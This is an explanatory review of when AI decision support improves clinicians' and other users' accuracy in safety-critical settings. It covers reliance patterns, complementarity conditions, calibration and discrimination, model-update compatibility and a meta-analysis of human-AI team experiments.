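# Human-machine teaming in safety-critical decisions: improving the decision-maker and improving the model

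## What is the difference between improving a decision-maker and improving a model?

Decision support systems inform or advise a person who then makes the final decision. Doctors use them to read scans, judges to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, child-protection workers to screen reports of abuse, and pilots and military officers to interpret more sensor data than they could sort by hand. Developers usually describe the quality of such a system by how often it is right. Researchers who study human-machine teaming, in which a person and a machine work together on one task, instead want to know how often the person is right when using the system.

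A study of knee scans shows the difference. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed the study, in which 12 radiologists recorded a judgement of each scan, saw a simulated AI's judgement of it, and then gave a final answer. The radiologists were right 76% of the time on their own and 77% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

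Those figures are the unaided accuracy, the AI-alone accuracy and the team accuracy, and comparing them only makes sense if they come from the same cases. When the team does better than the unaided person, the result is augmentation. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, asks for more: the team has to beat the person and the AI. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

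$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

where each $L$ is the error over a set of cases with known answers. The knee radiologists achieved augmentation, by about one percentage point, and missed complementarity. On accuracy alone, a hospital would have done better to send out the AI's answers.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) found the same ordering when it reanalysed two studies covering six clinical settings and 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and skin lesions. In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored above unaided clinicians and below the model alone, though in two the gain over unaided clinicians is small enough to be noise. Other orderings are possible, and *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models when the team, the AI alone or the unaided person is most accurate.

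### What can happen to a piece of advice

An overall percentage doesn't show what happened on each scan. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, and researchers call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns. The counts below are from the knee study, but the torn ligament is only an illustration.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | What happened | Example | Count |
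|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | Correct agreement | | 947 |
| wrong | right | right | Good advice accepted | The radiologist misses a torn ligament, the AI flags it, and the radiologist looks again and reports it | 46 |
| wrong | right | wrong | Under-reliance | The radiologist misses the tear and dismisses the AI's flag | 238 |
| right | wrong | right | Bad advice rejected | The radiologist sees the tear and reports it, although the AI rates the knee healthy | 202 |
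| right | wrong | wrong | Over-reliance | The radiologist sees the tear, then drops the finding because the AI rates the knee healthy | 21 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | Shared error | Both miss the tear | 82 |
| right | right | wrong | Correct agreement abandoned | | 11 |
| wrong | wrong | right | Recovery against both | | 1 |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The names vary between papers and are sometimes contradictory. Campagner and colleagues, for example, use "beneficial over-reliance" for the row in which good advice corrects the radiologist's error, although reliance is desirable there.

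Advice led the radiologists to correct 46 wrong answers and to change 21 right answers to wrong ones. Including the two rare outcomes in the bottom rows, they ended with 15 more correct answers out of 1,548, which is the one-point gain. They also rejected good advice 238 times, about five times as often as they took it, so under-reliance was the bigger loss in this study.

None of this would be visible without the first column. An experimenter who recorded only final decisions would find 103 scans on which the radiologist's answer matched wrong advice, and might attribute them all to over-reliance. But on 82 of those scans, the radiologist had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) mainly criticises the older literature for often measuring only the assisted decision. Even when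 the first judgement is recorded, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The advice may have had no effect, or it may have stopped the person from checking again.

Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, is one source of over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, measures it by counting correct first judgements that a wrong output overturned. In the knee data, this happened on 21 of the 223 scans where the radiologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, or about 9%. The measure is clean, but it only counts people who first form their own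 judgement, so it misses the purest form of the bias, in which a doctor waits for the machine's answer before looking properly.

### Why a 90% accurate model need not improve its users' decisions

A model that is 90% accurate will not necessarily help its users make better decisions. Suppose a doctor is right on 80 cases out of 100, a model is right on 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model is then right on 18 of the 20 cases the doctor gets wrong, and wrong on 8 of the 80 the doctor gets right. With the same model, the doctor would finish with 98 cases right by switching to its answer only in those 18 cases, 90 by always copying it, and 72 by switching only in those 8.

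The best-known real case is a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through written patient cases, some using only conventional reference sources and others also using GPT-4, and blinded experts scored their reasoning. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives median scores of 74% for physicians without GPT-4, 76% for physicians with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit or a small harm is still possible. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), notes that the model-only comparison was exploratory. Even so, anyone who saw only GPT-4's score of 92% would have expected it to help the physicians much more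 than it did.

A trial with 101 radiologists separates the quantities in another way, by holding the underlying model fixed. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave them GPT-4's advice on 20 cases in different formats. When the advice laid out a chain of reasoning, the radiologists' accuracy was 12.2 percentage points above that of a control group. When it listed five candidate diagnoses, the gain was 2.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reasoned answer was correct in 80% of cases, and the list contained the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases. (The first item on the list was right only 65% of the time, so the formats were not equally good advice.)

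The confusion persists partly because of what researchers choose to measure. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that the field conventionally counts a problem as solved when a system working alone beats a human working alone. They would keep such benchmarks, which are cheap and useful for screening, but they object that standalone tests measure something different from team tests, and that researchers often treat it as the only thing worth measuring.

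In medicine, testing a model against doctors is different from testing whether it helps them. The review *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* (2026) describes a model that was 90.5% accurate, compared with 57.5% and 70.0% for two neuroradiologists. The neuroradiologists improved with the model's help but still performed worse than the model alone. Many studies don't test whether the AI helps clinicians. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) groups 20 studies by what they compared the AI with: the reference standard alone in eight, specialists in five, non-specialist doctors or nurses in three, standard care in two and expert panels in two. Clinicians using the AI were not among the comparison groups. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, blame publishing incentives, because "AI outperforms physicians"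 makes for a more dramatic paper than a study of AI-assisted decisions.

Buyers then receive these numbers. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, warns hospitals against choosing a tool by its advertised features without considering the work it has to fit into. Nystrom adds that manufacturers' simulations tend to show the tool doing well in ordinary use, but buyers need to know where it fails.

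Regulatory authorisation does not reliably show that clinicians do better with a device. Hekler and Buettner report that of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 22 had been validated in a randomised controlled trial, the design best suited to comparing how clinicians do with and without a device. About 97% of AI devices reach the American market through a route that relies on similarity to an existing device and places less emphasis on proof of clinical usefulness.

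Deployment alone doesn't settle the matter either. Khosravi and Huo point out that a hospital running an assisted workflow sees only the team's results. To learn what the doctor or the model would have done alone, someone has to pay for the case to be done again. The hospital can easily count how often the two agree. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026) describes 102,059 virtual consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. But the clinicians had seen the list before choosing, so the figure could reflect good advice or deference to bad advice.

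### Better decisions, better skills and control

So far "better" has meant more accurate on the case at hand. People who favour keeping a human in the process often also want that person to be more skilled afterwards, including when the system is down. They may also want the person to control the outcome by being able to notice a wrong recommendation and change what happens. Kulveit and colleagues are right to list learning and a sense of control separately from task performance in their proposed measures, because a design can improve one and damage another.

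Nystrom distinguishes tools that extend a person's abilities from tools that take work away. A microscope extends the user's abilities, since the user still does the looking and gets better with practice. A diagnostic system that produces the answer leaves the clinician to monitor and evaluate its output. Such a system may well produce more correct diagnoses this year while giving the clinician less practice at diagnosing. Airlines sometimes make the opposite trade by encouraging pilots to fly by hand on occasion to maintain their skills, even though the automation could do the flying.

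Control is the easiest of these aims to claim on paper. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends that in high-risk uses such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons, AI serve only as a support tool and humans make the final decision. The knee radiologists had that authority, and on 21 scans they used it to replace a correct finding with a wrong one. A Financial Times column in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it. People's sense of control, which a questionnaire can measure, is therefore weak evidence that they have control.

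### When the average misleads

A decision is safety-critical when a mistake can cause severe or irreversible harm. Such decisions must often be made quickly, and the dangerous cases are often rare. Time pressure makes a person's right of veto less useful. The Straits Times describes military targeting that AI compresses from hours to minutes or even seconds, with a person still formally deciding. When dangerous cases are rare, a few terrible errors barely change the average, so it can hide them.

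One of the imaging studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, by Cao and colleagues, shows how misleading overall accuracy can be. Of 3,705 cases, 76 had the disease. Local radiologists found 25 of the 76 and the AI found 70, but the radiologists raised only 25 false alarms, compared with the AI's 198. The radiologists therefore had higher overall accuracy, 97.9% against 94.5%, even though they missed two-thirds of the patients with the disease.

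Averages can also hide what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. With AI help, the doctors' list of up to three diagnoses included a correct one 74.6% of the time, against 62.3% without. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching wrong diagnosis as their first choice 55.8% of the time, against 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. This difference could be chance (P = 0.09), and the assistant's maker is among the authors' affiliations, so little can be concluded from the study. But anyone judging safety needs this second comparison, which the overall gain of 12 points leaves out. Ferrario and colleagues similarly warn that a team can achieve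 complementarity overall while failing on a subgroup of patients.

### From dividing the work to judging the pair

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list of what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at". He credited people with improvisation, judgement and inductive reasoning, and machines with speed, force, routine repetition and computation. The list suggests giving each task to whichever does it better, and a contest between doctors and an AI is a modern way to find out which that is.

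Later human-factors researchers, among them Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, objected that handing over a task changes the work that remains. The person now has to follow what the machine is doing, judge when it has gone wrong and step in. How well that goes depends on the person, the machine and how the work is arranged between them. These researchers therefore treated the person and machine as a single system and studied how that system performs. The data from Campagner and colleagues fit this view. In a study of 21 endoscopists diagnosing bowel lesions, the endoscopists were right 77% of the time on their own, the AI tool 73%, and the endoscopists using the tool 80%. The knee radiologists had a more accurate AI but reached only 77% with it, which was below the AI's own accuracy. The team with the less accurate AI was therefore the more accurate team, but the tasks differ, so the comparison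 is only suggestive.

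## How can a more accurate model leave decisions no better, or worse?

The endoscopists and the knee radiologists differed in how they settled disagreements with the AI. A doctor who ends up with either their own first answer or the AI's can only gain or lose accuracy on cases where the two answers differ. Campagner and colleagues use this to derive an exact condition for complementarity. It has two parts:

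- **Human correction:** when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision follows the AI against the person's first view, the AI is right more often than wrong.

If the question has two possible answers and the final decision always matches the person's and the AI's answer when they agree, the team outperforms both of them exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold.

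The proof is subtraction. Write $p_{101}$ for the share of cases in which the first judgement is right (1), the advice is wrong (0) and the final decision is right (1), and do the same for the other seven reliance patterns. Then

$$\text{Person} = p_{100} + p_{101} + p_{110} + p_{111}$$

$$\text{AI} = p_{010} + p_{011} + p_{110} + p_{111}$$

$$\text{Team} = p_{001} + p_{011} + p_{101} + p_{111}$$

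Subtracting gives

$$\text{Team} - \text{AI} = (p_{101} - p_{010}) + (p_{001} - p_{110})$$

$$\text{Team} - \text{Person} = (p_{011} - p_{100}) + (p_{001} - p_{110})$$

If people never depart from an answer they share with the AI, $p_{001}$ and $p_{110}$ are zero and the last bracket disappears. The team then beats the AI exactly when $p_{101} > p_{010}$ (human correction) and beats the person exactly when $p_{011} > p_{100}$ (algorithmic correction). If people sometimes depart from shared answers, the two full equations still hold, and the last bracket shows whether those departures helped.

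### What happened in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues counted the reliance patterns in seven studies, including the two on knees and bowel lesions. The last two columns below show how disagreements ended.

| Task | Person | AI | Team | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Switched to AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
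| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

The knee radiologists satisfied algorithmic correction but failed human correction: when they held out against the AI, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. That accounts for most of the three points by which they trailed the AI. (Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans would give 1,440 readings, but the published counts sum to 1,548, so the shares are a safer guide than the totals.)

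The endoscopists diagnosing bowel lesions met both conditions, and with the model's help they did better than they or the model did alone. In 4% of readings they changed an answer that they and the model had agreed on, so the simple version of the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, though the full equations do. They corrected a shared mistake 245 times and abandoned a shared correct answer 173 times, so these changes added slightly to the gain, which came mostly from cases where they and the model had disagreed.

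Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but human correction held only in the three where the person was more accurate than the AI. Only those three achieved complementarity. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

The counts suggest instead that the knee radiologists' problem was keeping their wrong answers. In the four studies with the stronger AI, people who were right kept their answer against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time. The endoscopists diagnosing bowel lesions did so only 64% of the time, yet their team succeeded. The knee radiologists kept their wrong answers against correct advice 84% of the time, nearly as often as they kept their right ones, while the endoscopists kept only 23% of their wrong answers.

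This is partly a matter of arithmetic. When the AI is more accurate than the person, it is right in most of their disagreements. A person who is equally likely to keep their answer whether it is right or wrong will therefore keep more wrong answers than right ones. To beat the AI, they must be more likely to keep their answer when it is right, and the further ahead the AI is, the larger that difference must be. In disagreements, the ECG readers kept 86% of their right answers and 59% of their wrong ones, but this wasn't enough to beat the AI, which was right in about twice as many disagreements as they were.

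Five of the studies used a simulated AI, and the tasks differed, so the table illustrates the theorem but doesn't prove that a weaker AI makes a better partner.

### The most a team can gain

Now suppose that the person always picks the right answer whenever either member has it. The team is then wrong only when both members are wrong. Let $b$ be the share of cases where both are right, $u$ the share where the person is right and the AI wrong, and $v$ the share where the AI is right and the person wrong. The person alone scores $b + u$, the AI alone scores $b + v$, and perfect choice scores $b + u + v$. The gain over the better member is

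$$(b + u + v) - \max(b + u,\; b + v) = \min(u, v)$$

So even a perfect choice between the person's answer and the AI's improves on the more accurate of the two by only the smaller of the two shares. In the knee study, only the person was right in 14% of readings and only the AI in 18%, so perfect choice would have added 14 points to the AI's 80%. For bowel lesions the shares were 14% and 10%, so the maximum gain was 10 points. The radiologists could have gained more than the endoscopists, but they achieved none of that gain. Anyone who has both sets of answers can compute this maximum, as researchers did in 2026 for tasks in which people oversee AI systems.

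Complementarity gets harder as models improve because the team's gain over the AI alone can't be larger than the AI's error rate. A person working with a 98% accurate model can add at most two percentage points. This smaller potential gain isn't a reason to prefer a worse model, because the team may still be more accurate overall with the better one.

In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proves that a process that only selects among the given answers can never beat the best answer available in each case. Averaging can avoid this limit for numerical estimates, but not for a yes-or-no diagnosis, which has no middle answer. For example, if the right dose is 50 milligrams and the doctor proposes 40 while the AI proposes 60, their average is right although both proposals were wrong.

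The ceiling depends heavily on whether the team members make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the doctor was right on 80 cases out of 100 and the model on 90. Perfect choice between their answers reached 98 because their mistakes were unrelated. If the model's 10 mistakes all fall among the doctor's 20, the doctor is never right when the model is wrong, and the ceiling is 90.

A more accurate model can lower the best accuracy a team can reach. Suppose a doctor works with a model that is right on 85 of 100 cases, and both are wrong on 5. If the doctor always chose the right answer when either of them had it, the team would get 95 cases right. The developer then releases a model that is right on 90 cases, but the doctor also makes all 10 of its mistakes. The team can now get at most 90 right, five fewer than before, even though the new model is right on five more cases.

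In all seven clinical studies, shared mistakes were more common than they would have been if human and AI errors were unrelated, though the difference was negligible in the spinal X-ray study. For bowel lesions, the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong on 13% of readings, compared with the roughly 6% expected from unrelated errors. A plausible reason is that some lesions are hard for anyone to classify.

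Other researchers have reported related limits. Ferrario summarises a 2022 analysis by Donahue and colleagues, who assume that the team's error rate on each type of case lies between the person's and the AI's. Complementarity is then impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type of case, or if neither member's error rate varies by type. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, report that Steyvers and co-authors found in 2022 that complementarity requires the two members' accuracies to be close enough, and that how close depends on how strongly their confidence is correlated. Pairs of people seem to face the same limit. In a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, two people judging visual contrast together beat the better of the two only when their individual accuracies were similar.

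### Accuracy matters where the user relies on it

Users can't always tell when to trust a model's advice, so they need some clue, most commonly the model's stated confidence. A less accurate model can therefore be more useful if its confidence better indicates when its advice is right.

Suppose model A is right on 90 cases out of 100, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong. Model B is right on 88. It marks 80 cases as sure and gets 78 right, and marks the other 20 as unsure and gets 10 right. The user has an 80% chance of being right on each case.

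With model A, the user can't tell the 10 bad recommendations from the 90 good ones, so the best policy is to accept them all, which gives 90 correct decisions. With model B, the user can accept the 80 high-confidence answers and decide the other 20 cases themselves. The model gets 78 right and the user gets 16 right, for a total of 94 correct decisions.

The example depends on the user being 80% accurate on the unsure cases too. If the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the user, the advantage shrinks. At 60% accuracy on those 20 cases, the total is 90 and the two models tie, and below 60% model A is better.

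Model A could still be perfectly calibrated. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time qualifies. But Model A lacks discrimination, meaning its confidence scores don't separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Li and Steyvers measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Counting ties as half, Model A scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and Model B scores 0.86. Developers can often fix poor calibration after training by rescaling the confidence scores, but they usually can't improve discrimination without changing the model.

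Li and Steyvers also derive when a less accurate model with better discrimination forms the more accurate team with a person. Discrimination matters little when the person performs poorly, because the model then makes nearly all the decisions, but it matters more as the person improves. They tested these predictions using labels that people and image classifiers had given the same distorted photographs. Predicted and actual accuracy were closely correlated (0.92). However, a statistical rule combined the answers, so the test shows how useful the confidence scores could be to an ideal user, and people may use them less well.

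Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, build the user's choice into a formal model. The user either accepts a recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs $\beta$, and solving the case costs $\lambda$ in effort. Suppose the user solves any case correctly with probability $a$ and takes the model's confidence $p$ at face value. Accepting is then worth $p - (1-p)\beta$, solving is worth $a - (1-a)\beta - \lambda$, and the user accepts when

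$$p \geq a - \frac{\lambda}{1 + \beta}$$

A perfectly accurate user with an effort penalty of 0.5 and a mistake penalty of 1 should accept the model's recommendation only when its confidence is above 75%. If the mistake penalty rises to 5, this threshold rises to about 92%. Below the threshold, the user ignores the recommendation, so its accuracy has no effect on the decision. Standard training still optimizes the model for these cases, sometimes at the expense of cases where the user would accept its answer.

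Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff. Trained this way on hospital mortality data, a linear model lost 0.4 points of accuracy, but the expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760. On data about criminal reoffending, the most accurate linear model was right 67% of the time but gave an expected payoff of 0.485, less than the 0.5 the simulated user would have earned by working alone.

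These results are weaker than they look because the expected payoff gives credit according to the model's own confidence. When the researchers scored decisions as right or wrong instead, their method lowered the payoff on all four real datasets and raised it only on synthetic data. On the reoffending data, the most accurate model earned 0.520 by this measure, slightly more than the user alone. The argument that accuracy matters only where users rely on the model follows from the assumptions, but the experiments, which had no human subjects, don't show that training a model this way improves real decisions. The researchers also warn that accepting confident recommendations without further thought can be dangerous in practice, because conditions change and models fail in unexpected ways.

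### When an update breaks the user's expectations

Users rely on displayed confidence and on what they have learned from experience about where a system tends to fail. A new version can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

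Suppose the old version makes 5 mistakes per 100 patients, all on younger patients. The doctor checks the younger patients and catches every mistake, so the team gets all 100 right. The new version makes only 2 mistakes, but they are on elderly patients, whom she no longer checks, so the team gets 98 right.

The researchers tested this idea in an online game. Workers decided whether objects were defective with help from an AI called Marvin, which was initially right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents. Workers could instead pay to have the answer computed perfectly and break even. Always accepting earned zero on average, so the only way to make money was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

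Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got an update that introduced no new kinds of error (Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example), and they earned more. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously classified correctly. They did worse than workers would have done with no update, because they had to learn again when Marvin failed. This effect was unusually easy to isolate in the game because workers could not judge the objects themselves and had to rely on their knowledge of Marvin, whereas a doctor who can examine the patient has another chance to notice the mistake.

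To measure the problem in real models, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both the old and the new model get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}$$

A replacement model's compatibility score is the share of the cases the old model got right that the replacement also gets right, so a score of 1 means that the update introduces no new mistakes. One study compared models trained on 200 examples with replacements trained on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Every replacement was better at separating positive from negative cases, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 to 0.40. At 0.40, the replacement got wrong 60% of the cases that the old model had got right.

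Developers can reduce this by adding a penalty during training for mistakes that the old model didn't make. The penalty usually reduces accuracy only a little at first, and more as compatibility approaches 1. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the fuller paper from the same year, likewise presents this as a trade-off that developers can choose how to balance. They can only do so if they measure compatibility, which a comparison of the two versions' overall accuracy won't reveal.

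### Advice that overstates its confidence

If people underuse good advice, making it look more certain than it is can improve their decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with online workers. The workers identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit comment, or a person's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then adjust their response.

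In the first round, the advice was the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI, and it was roughly calibrated and about 80% accurate. Workers moved their slider only about half the time. Their accuracy rose from 64–73%, depending on the task, to 74–77%, but they would have done better by copying the advice.

The researchers used these data to predict how people respond to different levels of confidence, then chose a formula that raised the displayed confidence without changing the recommended answer. They recruited 50 new American participants for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the inflated advice. Participants who saw the inflated advice gave more accurate final answers on nearly all the tasks. In a further test in Britain, inflated advice raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across both countries, the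 improvement was unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.009).

This fits the correction theorem. In these tasks the advice was more accurate than the people, and it was right in most of their disagreements, so anything that made people defer to it more often was likely to help. The same method would probably have helped the knee radiologists. It could have worsened the endoscopists' diagnoses of bowel lesions, because the AI was wrong in most of their disagreements.

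Inflated confidence can also reduce users' trust over time, which a short experiment can't measure. A user who discovers that advice marked "95% sure" is right only 80% of the time may stop believing the display, even when it matters most. The participants weren't told whether they or the advice had been right, so they had little chance to find out. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts. They acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it isn't currently suitable for practical use. Their experiment supports the claim that calibrated advice can be suboptimal for real users more strongly than it supports deploying uncalibrated advice.

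### Why good confidence scores still guarantee nothing

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that a sensible rule, such as following whoever is more confident, can make decisions worse even when everyone's confidence is honest and everyone interprets it correctly.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Each member gives a probability that the answer is yes. These probabilities are calibrated, so the answer is yes in 80% of the cases to which a member assigns 80%. A fixed rule makes the decision using only these probabilities. The goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, with every mistake counting equally.

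Under these assumptions, a rule for combining the judgments of a person and an AI must essentially always follow the same one of them. Otherwise, there will be some population of cases on which it does worse than both the person alone and the AI alone. The only real exception is when the other member is completely certain, at exactly 0% or 100%.

The following population of 32 patients, built with the method in their proof, shows how this can happen.

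| Patients | Ill? | Person's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Answer of the more confident member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 25% | 80% | Ill (wrong) |
| 1 | Yes | 25% | 100% | Ill |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% | Ill |
| 3 | No | 80% | 25% | Ill (wrong) |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 25% | Ill |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | Ill |

Both members are perfectly calibrated. For example, the person gives 15 patients an 80% chance of illness, and 12 of them are ill. Each member alone gets 28 patients right. Following the more confident member or averaging the two probabilities gets 26 right.

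The rule fails because calibration describes each member separately. Of the 15 patients to whom the AI gives an 80% chance of illness, 12 are ill. But the person gives three of those 15 a 25% chance, and none of the three is ill. Once the person's answer is known, the AI's 80% is no longer the right estimate. Certainty is the exception, because when a calibrated member gives 100%, every such patient is ill, whatever the other member believes.

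Peng and colleagues suggest that this exception could support a workable arrangement in which one member decides and the other steps in only to fix obvious errors. But the guarantee requires real certainty, so it doesn't hold at 95% confidence or when a doctor feels certain but is sometimes wrong.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible population, so a rule can still work well on the patients that a particular hospital sees. The theorem also doesn't cover a doctor who looks at the scan again after a disagreement, because the doctor then has more information than the two probabilities. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two answers. If the aim is accurate probabilities, measured by squared error, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate of the two.

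The paper also explains why some ways of combining judgements do come with guarantees. Majority votes can beat individual voters when each is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, but nobody can assume that a doctor and an AI make independent mistakes. The other way is to learn from past cases how the members' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Systems that learn when to defer to a person use this information. In the example above, records would show that a patient is healthy whenever one member gives 25% and the other gives 80%, and a rule using that fact would get all 32 patients right.

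Learning such a rule also takes the doctor's unaided answers, which a hospital running an assisted workflow doesn't normally have.

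## Does AI advice improve judgement in controlled experiments?

Experimenters can collect people's unaided answers, which hospitals usually lack. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of such experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 and kept 74, all of which reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

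The researchers compared human-AI teams with two baselines: unaided people, and whichever of the person and the AI performed better alone. The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the team scored half a standard deviation above the baseline.

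| Team compared with | Results included | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better member | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better member | Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better member | AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better member | Decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better member | Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

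On average, people did better with the AI than without it (augmentation), but worse than the better of the two would have done alone, so they did not achieve complementarity.

The benefit of AI advice depended largely on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. One paper in the collection used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on the hotel reviews and 9 on the birds, but people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone only on the birds.

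Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. They may be right, but averages can't show whether they are, and some of the pattern comes from the same arithmetic that put the knee radiologists at a disadvantage.

Results also depended on whether the task was a decision or creation. Decision tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as most safety-critical judgements require, while creation tasks involved producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The apparent gain on creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.006). The study's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), goes somewhat beyond this evidence in describing creative collaborations as often better than humans or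 AI working independently.

The researchers think creative work benefits because it mixes parts that suit a person with routine parts that suit a machine. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the AI and the person each answered the whole question and the person then chose. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether dividing the work is better.

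### How far the average can be trusted

The search ended in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, so the pooled results are weak evidence about current models. The individual results also vary widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of that variation is not due to sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular system.

The gain over unaided people is probably somewhat overstated. Smaller studies tended to report larger gains, as one would expect if researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared the team with its better member. That comparison may have a smaller bias against the team, because the researchers identified the better member from the scores themselves, and the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to be an overestimate.

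Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that adding a person to a more accurate AI may be worthwhile if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. Most of the experiments they pooled reported only a single overall score, which cannot show whether people do this.

### Doctors with a language model

More recent trials have used large language models, which doctors can consult in ordinary language. In one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians who used it. Goh and colleagues ran the trial in late 2023, so its scores are out of date, but their methods still matter for interpreting later trials.

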